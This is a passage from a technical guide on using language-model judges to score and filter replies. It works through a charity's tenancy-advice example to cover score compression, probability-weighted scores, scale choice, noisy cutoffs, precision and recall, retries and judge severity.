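GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5 can give top scores but tends not to when they are deserved. It also suggests that GPT-5 couldn't distinguish the 4s from the 5s, in which case stretching the scale wouldn't separate them. Stretching is more promising at the low end, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved one and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1. So it could distinguish the two, but its standard for a 0 was too strict.

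Adding five scored example drawings for each level raised GPT-5's accuracy on the true 5s from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the true 0s. Similarly, in *MADRAG* (2026), adding retrieved material to the prompt reduced the pull towards the middle on essays with extreme human scores. Without retrieval, having several models debate the score did not correct this pull.

### What decides which pattern appears

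Where scores bunch depends largely on the outputs. Fluent chatbot answers rarely look terrible, so a judge that uses a narrow range will probably place most of them in the upper half of the scale. School essays and patients' drawings include some very poor work, so a narrow range is visible at both ends. The patterns can also overlap, as in *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), where a judge's scores for 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, clustered near the middle but were also somewhat inflated.

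A more detailed rubric may help, but it is not enough. The essay and clock prompts described every score level, and the scores still moved towards the middle.

A judge may also score more strictly than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings at the top two of five levels, but none of the five judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% there. The researchers suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions, such as how many mistakes a top essay may contain. If so, the charity could reduce the gap by adding its advisers' unwritten rules to the rubric. This explanation is tentative, because another model given the same criteria agreed with the human ratings about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

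### Using the judge's probabilities

Bunched scores are hard to correct later, even with human ratings. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to match the best model's whole-number scores to the human scale. Agreement fell from 0.575 to 0.538 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more. The whole-number scores left too few places to set the boundaries between levels of the human scale.

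Many judges have finer information available. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature 0, the program receives only the most probable score, the mode. The probability-weighted score uses the mean instead:

*S* = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *k* runs over the permitted scores and *p*(*k*) is the probability of each, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two of the charity's replies might look like this:

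| Reply about | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent increases | 5% | 60% | 35% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Lodgers | 35% | 60% | 5% | 7 | 6.7 |

Both replies would normally score 7, but their weighted scores differ. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that many different score distributions have the same mode, so keeping only the mode discards the judge's uncertainty.

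The charity would need a new cutoff for weighted scores. If the judge gives a reply a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, the reply passes a cutoff of 8 on its most probable score but fails on its weighted score of 7.6. Weighted scores also tend to fall short of the ends of the scale, since a reply can reach 10 only if the judge puts all the probability on 10.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode using four judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without explaining its reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

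Nearly all of that improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean picked the better response in 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy.

A fixed cutoff depends on how well scores match an absolute standard, and the evidence that weighting improves this match is weaker. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, weighting made judges' scores finer but did not improve their correlation with existing ratings of single responses. For Phi-4, the correlation was 0.59 with both ordinary ten-point scores and weighted ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.61 with ordinary scores and 0.60 with weighted ones.

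Rao and Callison-Burch tested decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They compared the most probable level with the expected level, rounded to the nearest whole level, and found mixed results. For a model called Jev, the expected level matched human labels significantly more often on four of seven datasets and was never significantly worse. For Perplexity's Decider, it was better on two datasets and worse on two. On the English learners' essays, it raised Jev's exact agreement only from 13.4% to 15.3%. Averaging can't produce many high scores if the model assigns little probability to the high levels.

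### When the probabilities don't help

The charity's judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, which can remove most of the useful uncertainty. Once the judge has written that a reply is clear but leaves out the deadline, one score may be almost certain. On RewardBench, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on a 1–9 scale was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

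Removing the explanation made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, but from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's most probable score was slightly better with an explanation. The study used models from 2024 and one reasoning prompt for each type of judging, so the charity should test its own judge both ways. It could ask for the explanation after the score, but the explanation would then only justify a number already given.

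Some services don't provide token probabilities, and others provide them only for the most probable tokens, typically the top 20. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that this limit made almost no difference for yes-or-no questions. Twenty tokens should usually be enough for a ten-point scale but may not cover a 100-point one. If the service returns no probabilities, the charity can approximate the weighted score by averaging the scores from repeated runs, which costs more.

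The probabilities may also be misleading. Weighted scores from Qwen3 14B identified the better response 64% of the time on average, compared with 74% for ordinary ten-point scores. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the gap to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A program that reads only the first token could read a 10 as a 1, which would give some of the best responses very low scores. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the prompt and produced no usable weighted scores.

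A judge's mean score can be correct even when the probabilities behind it are implausible. A 30% chance of a 3 and a 70% chance of a 4 give a mean of 3.7, and so do a 32.5% chance of a 1 and a 67.5% chance of a 5. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) therefore compares the judge's whole score distribution with the human one.

The charity may be able to use both kinds of score together. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining judges, ordinary scores alone gave an average rank correlation of 0.263, probability-based scores alone gave 0.310, and using both gave 0.367. The charity should record how it extracted its scores, because the same cutoff means something different for each kind.

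### Asking for a yes or a no

The charity could instead ask the judge a yes-or-no question, whether a reply is good, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that this worked about as well as ten-point scores for choosing between two responses, and better for Qwen3 14B (78% against 74%). It was worse at matching ratings of single responses. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation with those ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.53, partly because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

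*Auditing the Judge* found the same bunching when models checked solutions to maths problems, with between 68% and 96% of the probabilities near one end. On one dataset, 4,883 probabilities from Gemma 3 took only 418 distinct values, so most solutions shared their exact value with at least one other. Llama 3.1 produced 1,686 distinct values on the same dataset. Even 418 values allow many more cutoffs than a ten-point scale does. The program recorded 0.5 whenever neither "yes" nor "no" was among the available tokens. This happened at most 7 times in 4,883 records, but a judge that follows the answer format less reliably could create a false spike in the middle of the histogram.

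Most values are near the ends of the scale, so cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 give nearly the same results. A charity that wanted to be stricter would have to distinguish between values such as 0.97 and 0.99, and it shouldn't assume that 0.97 means a 97% chance of being acceptable. Rao and Callison-Burch compared decision models' probabilities with how often texts met a criterion. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 0.06 to 0.10. The Decider's were off by 0.08 on chemistry answers and 0.15 on health advice, where its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low.

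### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts quality from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Training one requires access to these activations and a set of better and worse responses.

Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on three models. For Qwen3 14B, the probe chose the better response 78% of the time, so it recovered information the weighted scores had missed. For Prometheus, accuracy rose from 66% with ten-point scores to 73%. But for Phi-4, correlation with ratings of single responses fell from 0.59 to about 0.47, and results varied considerably between training runs. A probe trained on pairs learns which response is better, so its output has no natural cutoff for "acceptable", and the charity would need human ratings to set one.

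### Changing the scale

It seems natural to spread scores out by offering more of them. The results from Girrbach and colleagues show why this can fail. They report agreement with GPT-4 both with and without ties, which makes it possible to work out what happened to the ties when the scale grew from five points to ten:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Other response scored higher |
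|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Only Llama's scores clearly became more informative on the longer scale. InternLM's ties halved, but its right and wrong choices increased by almost the same amount, as they would if the ties had been broken at random. Qwen's wrong choices increased slightly more than its right ones.

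Even longer scales have not done better. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced their 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale, ties between GPT-4o's most probable scores rose from 17% to 20%, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The mean didn't improve either.

Scores may bunch partly because judges keep returning to familiar numbers. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. The share of scores that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than a tenth of the range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a maths test, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended prompts. Defining the top score could help when a judge rarely gives it, but could worsen bunching when many scores are already at the top.

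*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for a short scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

However, 0–10 was best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to the charity's replies, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, too few to settle differences this small. The human raters also rescored every item on each scale, so the human scores used as the standard changed along with the judge's. Li and colleagues' results give the charity a good reason to try 0–5, but not to expect it to work better on tenancy advice. It would also be unsafe to double the new scores and keep the cutoff of 8. When Kim and colleagues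 moved from 0–5 to 0–10, 20% of scores on an instruction-following test changed by more than a tenth of the range, though some of that may have been normal variation between repeated scorings.

### Splitting the score into separate criteria

The charity could also replace the overall score with several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply states the law correctly, whether it gives the deadline, and whether it says where to get help. The number of "yes" answers becomes the score, and anyone can see why a reply lost a point.

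Some of the judge's individual yes-or-no answers will still be wrong. The three main language-model judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched human verdicts on 76 to 79% of yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and 70 to 80% for health advice.

Jordan and colleagues tried a related method with numerical scores. They divided an essay rubric into five traits, scored each trait in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call. With Gemma 3 12B, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.680 to 0.813, and three other models also improved. But the scores for each trait still clustered near the middle. Averaging the trait scores instead of using the final call lowered kappa by 0.05 to 0.19, so counting "yes" answers may lose some of the benefit. The test used only 48 essays, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

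A checklist can also create a new ceiling. If 95% of replies meet each of five criteria, and the criteria are independent, 77% of replies will score 5 out of 5. The charity should try its questions on a sample of replies and replace those that nearly every reply passes, unless failing one is serious enough to reject a reply outright. For example, it should keep a question that checks whether the reply states the law correctly, and reject any reply that fails it, however clear the reply is.

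## Calculating what a fixed cutoff does to noisy scores

Once the charity has measured its judge's noise and looked at the histogram, it can estimate how many replies will pass the cutoff, how many of those will be good enough, and how many good replies it will reject. Suppose the next 1,000 replies answer harder questions, so their true quality averages 6.5 instead of the 7 assumed in the earlier table, again with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's only error is repeat noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The quality bar and the cutoff are both 8.

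An error of one point is more than the 0.6 points of repeat noise reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but a real judge also makes errors that stay the same from run to run, and these can be larger than the repeat noise. In *MÖVE*, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much across three judges as across one judge's repeated runs. When a program scores each reply only once, the results depend on the total error, not on how much of it is repeat noise.

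### Why passing replies are worse than their scores

A reply that scores 8.5 could be a 7.5 that the judge overrated or a 9.5 that it underrated. The two errors are equally likely, but this batch has about 55 times as many replies near 7.5 as near 9.5. A score of 8.5 is therefore too high 92% of the time.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If someone picks outputs for their extreme scores, the true quality of those outputs will on average be closer to the group's average than the scores suggest. This happens even with an unbiased judge, whose errors cancel out over all 1,000 replies, because replies are more likely to pass the cutoff when errors raise their scores.

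The replies that pass have an average score of 8.7 and an average true quality of 7.6. If the charity scored the same replies again, their average score would drop to about 7.6, and only 38% would pass.

The best estimate of a reply's true quality moves its score part of the way back to the average:

expected quality = μ + *R* × (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average quality of the batch, *x* is the score and *R* is the reliability, which is 0.5 in this example. A reply that scores 8 has an expected quality of 7.25, and the score must be at least 9.5 for the expected quality to meet the bar. A reply that scores 10 still has only a 64% chance of meeting it.

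### Calculating precision and recall

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the main formulas for a general model of fallible evaluators. The chance that a reply of true quality *q* passes a cutoff *c* is:

*P*(pass) = Φ((*q* − *c*) / σₑ)

The standard deviation of the noise is σₑ, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A spreadsheet can calculate Φ(*z*). With a cutoff of 8 and σₑ = 1, a reply of quality 7 passes 16% of the time, a reply of quality 8 passes 50%, and a reply of quality 9 passes 84%.

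Across the whole batch, the variances of quality and noise add up, so the scores have a standard deviation σₓ of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The share of replies that pass is Φ((μ − *c*) / σₓ), or 14%, but only 7% have quality above the cutoff.

Precision and recall both depend on the share of replies that meet the bar and also pass. Statistical software can calculate this share from a two-dimensional bell curve. A program can also split the batch into narrow bands of quality, multiply the number of replies in each band by their chance of passing, and add up the results. Grouped into wider bands, the expected counts look like this:

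| True quality | Replies | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 67 | 44 |
| 7 to 8 | 242 | 70 |
| 6 to 7 | 383 | 28 |
| Below 6 | 308 | 2 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 144 |

Precision is about 30% (44 of 144) and recall is about 66% (44 of 67). Most of the 100 false accepts are less than a point below the bar, but 30 are further below it. Whether the charity can tolerate this depends on what mistakes a reply of quality 7.5 contains.

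The average true quality of the published replies also has a formula:

average quality = μ + (σ<sub>q</sub>² / σₓ) × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*c* − μ) / σₓ

The standard deviation of true quality is σ<sub>q</sub>, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. With the charity's numbers, *z* is 1.06 and the result is 7.6. Replacing σ<sub>q</sub>² / σₓ with σₓ gives the average score, 8.7.

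Overall accuracy is again a poor summary because a program that rejected every reply would be right on 93% of them, compared with 88% for the judge.

### Taylor and Russell's tables for hiring

Employers who hire by test score have the same problem, since the test only partly predicts how well someone will do the job. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) contains tables showing what share of the people hired would be satisfactory. Looking up that share takes three numbers: the share of current employees who are satisfactory, the share of applicants the company will hire, and the test's validity, which is the correlation between test scores and job performance.

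Taylor and Russell wanted to show that weak tests were more useful than people thought. By the usual measure of the time, a test with a validity of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. But if half of a company's current employees are satisfactory and it hires the top 30% of applicants on such a test, 74% of the new employees should be satisfactory, or 84% if it hires only the top 10%.

The charity's judge has a validity of 0.71, the square root of its reliability. Taylor and Russell have no table for a batch in which 7% of replies are good enough, but interpolating between their tables for 5% and 10% gives a precision of about 31%, almost the same as the direct calculation gives.

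The same argument applies to the charity. Filtering with the judge raises the share of good replies from 7% to 30%, which would save an adviser a lot of time if they read every reply that passed. It is far less suitable for publishing replies that nobody has checked.

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for the R package personnelSelectionUtility, shows how to work backwards from a target precision to the validity needed to reach it. For the charity to reach 80% precision without raising the cutoff, the standard deviation of the judge's error would have to fall from 1 point to about 0.22, a reliability of 0.95.

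These are expected values, and small batches will vary around them. If the charity published 20 replies, it should expect about six good ones, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising.

### What changes the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The row for an average quality of 7 matches the earlier example, where stable errors and repeat noise also had a combined standard deviation of 1.

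| Assumption | Replies that meet the bar | Published | Precision | Recall | Average score of published replies | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 67 | 144 | 30% | 66% | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Average quality 7 | 159 | 240 | 45% | 68% | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Average quality 6 | 23 | 79 | 18% | 64% | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise of 0.5 | 67 | 90 | 56% | 75% | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Noise of 1.5 | 67 | 203 | 20% | 61% | 9.0 | 7.3 |

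**Rarer good outputs.** Precision falls from 45% to 18% as average quality drops from 7 to 6, although the judge is equally noisy throughout. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which deals with maths problems, has a simple formula for this effect. If a share α of answers is correct, every correct answer passes, and a wrong answer passes with probability ε, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is:

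(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

With ε at 10%, wrong answers make up 9% of passes when half of all answers are correct, and 66% when only 5% are.

The formula treats ε as fixed, but with a cutoff it changes with the batch, so the charity can't assume that error rates measured on one batch will hold for the next. When the charity's average quality drops from 6.5 to 6, fewer replies fall just short of the bar, and the share of substandard replies that pass drops from 11% to 7%. The old error rates would give a predicted precision of 12% instead of 18%.

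As the noise in the judge's scores rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the charity publishes more than twice as many replies. Their average score rises, but their true quality falls. If the charity monitored only the scores, it would mistake the added noise for better replies.

Noise can also differ between topics. Suppose the judge has noise of 0.5 on deposits and 1.5 on eviction, and the replies on both topics are equally good. With the same cutoff, 9% of the deposit replies and 20% of the eviction replies would be published, and the published eviction replies would be much worse. Arbuzov shows that, in general, when the cutoff is above the average, members of a noisier group pass more often, and those that pass are worse.

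If the judge rounds to the nearest whole number, a cutoff of 8 works like a cutoff of 7.5, because anything it would have scored 7.5 or more becomes 8 or higher. The charity then publishes 240 replies instead of 144, precision drops to 23% and recall rises to 81%. If it uses the next available cutoff, 9, which works like 8.5, it publishes only 79. If the judge always rounds down, a cutoff of 8 works as the formulas assume. The rubric may not determine how the judge rounds, so the charity should check the calculated pass rate against the real one.

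Judge models may score clearly good or bad outputs more consistently than middling ones. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) quotes the American testing standards, which require test makers to report measurement error at several score levels unless they have evidence that it is constant.

Suppose the charity's judge has noise of 1.1 for replies with a true quality between 5 and 7.5, and 0.5 for all others. The average variance is still about 1. The charity now publishes 154 replies, with a precision of 33% and a recall of 75%. Recall is higher because the judge's scores are less noisy for good replies, but the charity publishes about as many substandard replies as before. If it had measured noise only on its best replies, it would have assumed noise of 0.5 for all replies and expected a precision of 56%.

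### Rerunning failures until they pass

A developer who knows that scores are noisy might have the program score a failed reply again, so that one unlucky run doesn't eliminate a good reply. If each run passes the reply with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A reply of quality 7 passes about once in six tries, but has a 58% chance of passing at least once in five. Allowing five tries lowers the quality at which a reply has an even chance of passing from 8 to about 6.9, though the cutoff in the code is still 8.

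Allowing every reply up to five tries would raise recall from 66% to 99%, but the charity would publish 386 replies instead of 144, and precision would fall to 17%. Because the program retries only replies that fail, most of the additional replies that pass by luck would be substandard.

Stable errors reduce this effect because the judge repeats them on every run. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. With the earlier mix of stable errors (0.6) and repeat noise (0.8), a reply of quality 7 would on average have a 46% chance of passing at least once in five runs, still nearly three times its chance on a single run.

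Many pipelines generate a new reply after a failure instead of rescoring the old one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives what happens when the probabilities are the same for every attempt. If an attempt passes with probability *s*, and is both wrong and passes with probability *b*, the pipeline needs 1/*s* attempts on average. The reply it accepts is wrong with probability *b*/*s*, however many attempts it took. If each new reply were drawn at random from the charity's batch, the pipeline would need about seven attempts per question, and 70% of the replies it accepted would be substandard.

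In practice, the model gets easy questions right within a few attempts, so the program spends the remaining attempts on harder questions, where a pass is more likely to be a mistake. If the model can't answer a question properly and the judge passes 5% of its bad drafts, the program has a 64% chance of publishing a bad reply within twenty attempts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in coding problems, where a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts for both Llama 3.1 70B and Code Llama 7B. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each false positive, further attempts soon stopped helping and then made results worse. If the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

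*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) tested a pipeline that retried an answer only if it failed a set of public tests. Separate final tests then showed which accepted answers were wrong:

| Model | Wrong among accepted first answers | Wrong among answers accepted on a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith | 17 of 54 (31%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Gemma | 9 of 49 (18%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

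Ornith's retries were less reliable than its first answers, as the theory predicts, but Gemma's were not. The counts are too small to settle the question. Another problem with this design is that the program never rechecked accepted answers, so retries could not correct those 26 mistakes among the first answers.

Retries can also hide the difference between a good model and a bad one. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a judge approved or rejected code written by a base model and by a trained version of it. Their success rates differed by 16 percentage points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.7 points when one approval in 128 attempts counted as success. Running the code still showed a difference between the models, and the judge had approved many answers that were not valid code.

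A few retries do little harm if the judge rarely passes bad answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares a judge with a checker that rejects good answers at the same rate but never passes a bad one. It proves that the judge's success rate is lower by at most the number of attempts times its false-pass rate. With five attempts and a false-pass rate of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. At the charity's rate of 11%, the limit is 54 points, which guarantees very little.

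### Noisy scores can still rank whole systems

A judge that is too noisy to select single replies may be good enough to choose the model that writes them. Suppose the charity tries a second model whose replies average 6.7 instead of 6.5. A single score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it is almost no help in telling which model is better. With 1,000 scores per model, the standard error is 0.045 for each average and 0.063 for the difference between them, so the judge would rank the better model higher 99.9% of the time.

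Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, tested this on five tasks with known results. Each task had 25 versions of an AI agent, with different prompts and models, and 50 runs of each version. On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores correlated with the true results at 0.41 for single runs of the same version and at 0.96 for version averages. The evaluator picked the better of two versions 87% of the time. Averaging helped less on the two weakest tasks, business management and data extraction from non-disclosure agreements, where the evaluator picked the better version only 64% of the time.

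*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports the same contrast in public benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline, and Ayyagari ran the comparison ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of individual verdicts, but the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in every run.

Verdicts changed across runs in only 12.5% of the comparisons, but in those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A pipeline that acted on each verdict separately would make nearly arbitrary decisions about those answers, even though the rankings looked stable.

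Averages don't always give a stable ranking. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs because several models were nearly tied. Repeated runs also couldn't remove some differences between judges. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models where one was expected to beat the other. Gemini's results matched 12 of these expectations on every run, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them.

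Mishler explains that a judge can overrate both systems and still rank them correctly. But if its scores favour the worse system by more than the real difference in quality, averaging more of them only makes the wrong ranking more certain. This could happen if the charity's second model wrote longer replies and the judge gave longer replies higher scores. Even if the ranking is right, the better model's replies average only 6.7, well below the cutoff.

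### Where the normal model fails

The bell-curve model can work well when each score is an average of several people's ratings. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some of its papers to two independent committees. Arbuzov used the measured correlation between the committees' scores to calculate that one committee would reject 48.1% of the papers the other accepted in 2014. The actual figure was 49.5%. For 2021, the model predicted about 49%, and the actual figure was 50.6%. This is only a mild test, because the uncertainty in the 2014 correlation allows predictions from 44% to 52%. Averaged reviewer scores are also smoother than the whole numbers that most judge models produce.

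The model can be badly wrong when quality doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose 67 of the charity's replies are excellent, with a quality of 9, and the other 933 contain a legal mistake and have a quality of 6. The same share of replies meets the bar as before, and the noise is still 1. But the charity would publish about 78 replies, with a precision of 73% instead of 30%, because no replies have a quality just below the bar. Reliability would be lower, at 0.36 instead of 0.5. The charity can't predict precision from reliability unless it also knows how quality is distributed around the bar.

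When scores are bunched, as in the earlier histogram where 610 replies score 7, no formula based on an average and a standard deviation will accurately predict how much the pass rate drops when the cutoff rises from 7 to 8.

The errors may also run more in one direction than the other. In Zhu's test of science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's leniency raised scores by an average of 0.46 points out of 10. A calculation that assumes symmetrical noise would therefore overestimate false rejects and underestimate false accepts. Five of the 130 checklist items also accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. When a fault in the rubric affects every reply to the same question, the number of false accepts can vary much more from batch to batch than it would if the errors were independent.

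Some statistics that seem to estimate the accuracy of pass/fail decisions without human labels measure something else. Zhu tested one of them, the dependability index Φ(λ), which is unrelated to the Φ in the formulas above. With pass marks from 4 to 7 out of 10, the judge's decisions were right 90 to 96% of the time, while the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Even for scores with no errors, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

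The documentation for personnelSelectionUtility recommends simulation when the data are skewed or cut off at one end. The charity could use human scores from a sample of replies as its distribution of true quality, then add errors drawn from the actual differences between the judge's scores and the human scores. It should draw each error from replies of similar quality, so that the simulation preserves any extra noise in the middle of the scale. It can then apply the cutoff and count the results without assuming a bell curve.

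## Correcting for shifts between judges and model versions

The calculations so far assumed a judge with no severity, whose errors average out to zero. Real judges differ in severity, so a cutoff of 8 can select quite different replies when the charity changes its judge or a provider updates the model behind it.

Take the batch in which 67 of 1,000 replies meet the bar, and suppose three judges score it. They are equally noisy and differ only in severity:

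| Judge | Published | Precision | Recall | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 point too low | 39 | 51% | 30% | 0.71 |
| No severity | 144 | 30% | 66% | 0.71 |
| Scores 1 point too high | 362 | 17% | 91% | 0.71 |

The correlation is the same in every row because it depends only on how far each score is above or below that judge's average, and a constant shift doesn't change those distances. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't rule out compression either.

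### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit provides the most detailed evidence on severity. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays, three times each in the main comparison. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli preregistered it, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were American school essays, each scored by two trained raters. One model became unavailable partway through, so only 11 judges scored the American essays.

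Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points higher on average than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet the two models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, at .50 and .53, and the correlations for all 12 judges were between .47 and .56.

On the American essays, the gap between the harshest and most generous of the 11 judges was 15 to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the raters.

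The variance in the ENEM scores came from these sources:

| Source of variance | Share | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% | Mostly *q* |
| Differences between essay questions | 3.5% | Mostly *q* |
| Severity | 16.7% | *s* |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% | *d* |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay question | 1.0% | *d* |
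| Repeat noise | 7.8% | *e* |

The first two rows also include any error that all the judges share. Severity accounts for twice as much variance as repeat noise. A judge's reactions to particular essays account for almost as much variance as severity does, and a constant correction does not remove it.

A severity estimate may not hold for a new prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from harsh to generous (rank correlation .89), but rewording the English one changed the order more (.56). Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five part-scores also made some judges much harsher and others more generous. The charity should measure severity again whenever it changes its rubric.

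Sunkavalli also checked for compression. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because some essays reach the top fifth only through a lucky human score. For a fairer check, Sunkavalli grouped the American essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors don't depend on the grouping.

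All 11 judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge exaggerated the differences. A constant correction that works on one task may therefore fail on another.

Several of the preregistered predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not change how the judges ranked on agreement with people by more than chance would. The largest reversal was .029 on quadratic weighted kappa, against a threshold of .107, though the test could have missed smaller ones. The judges were also not generally as accurate as people. The best judge came closer to one trained rater than the other rater did on only one of the four American sets.

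Another preregistered test suggested that judge models let an overall impression influence their part-scores more than people do. A fairer comparison on the same essays reversed that result, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

The audit has one author and covers only essays. The judges scored them through one service, Amazon Bedrock, and could do little reasoning before giving a score. The ENEM scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it. If the websites' markers were too generous, every judge would look harsher than it is, but the 219-point spread among the judges would stay the same.

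### What severity did at a cutoff of 600

Sunkavalli then tested how a judge's severity affects pass/fail decisions, in an analysis added after the preregistration. Amazon's Nova Lite scored the ENEM essays 148 points too low on average, so it would typically give an essay worth 700 about 550. At a cutoff of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's, and only 1% did the reverse.

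The correction used an anchor set of 100 essays with human scores. Sunkavalli averaged the differences between Nova Lite's scores and the human ones, subtracted that average from the model's scores on 400 other essays, and repeated the procedure with 200 random splits. Wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10% of all essays, while wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%.

The corrected judge still misclassified 26% of the essays. Adding about 148 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the cutoff to about 452, so it can't improve Nova Lite's ranking of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges is fit to make such decisions unassisted, even after correction.

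### When the model version changes

A provider's update can change severity as much as switching to another company's model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
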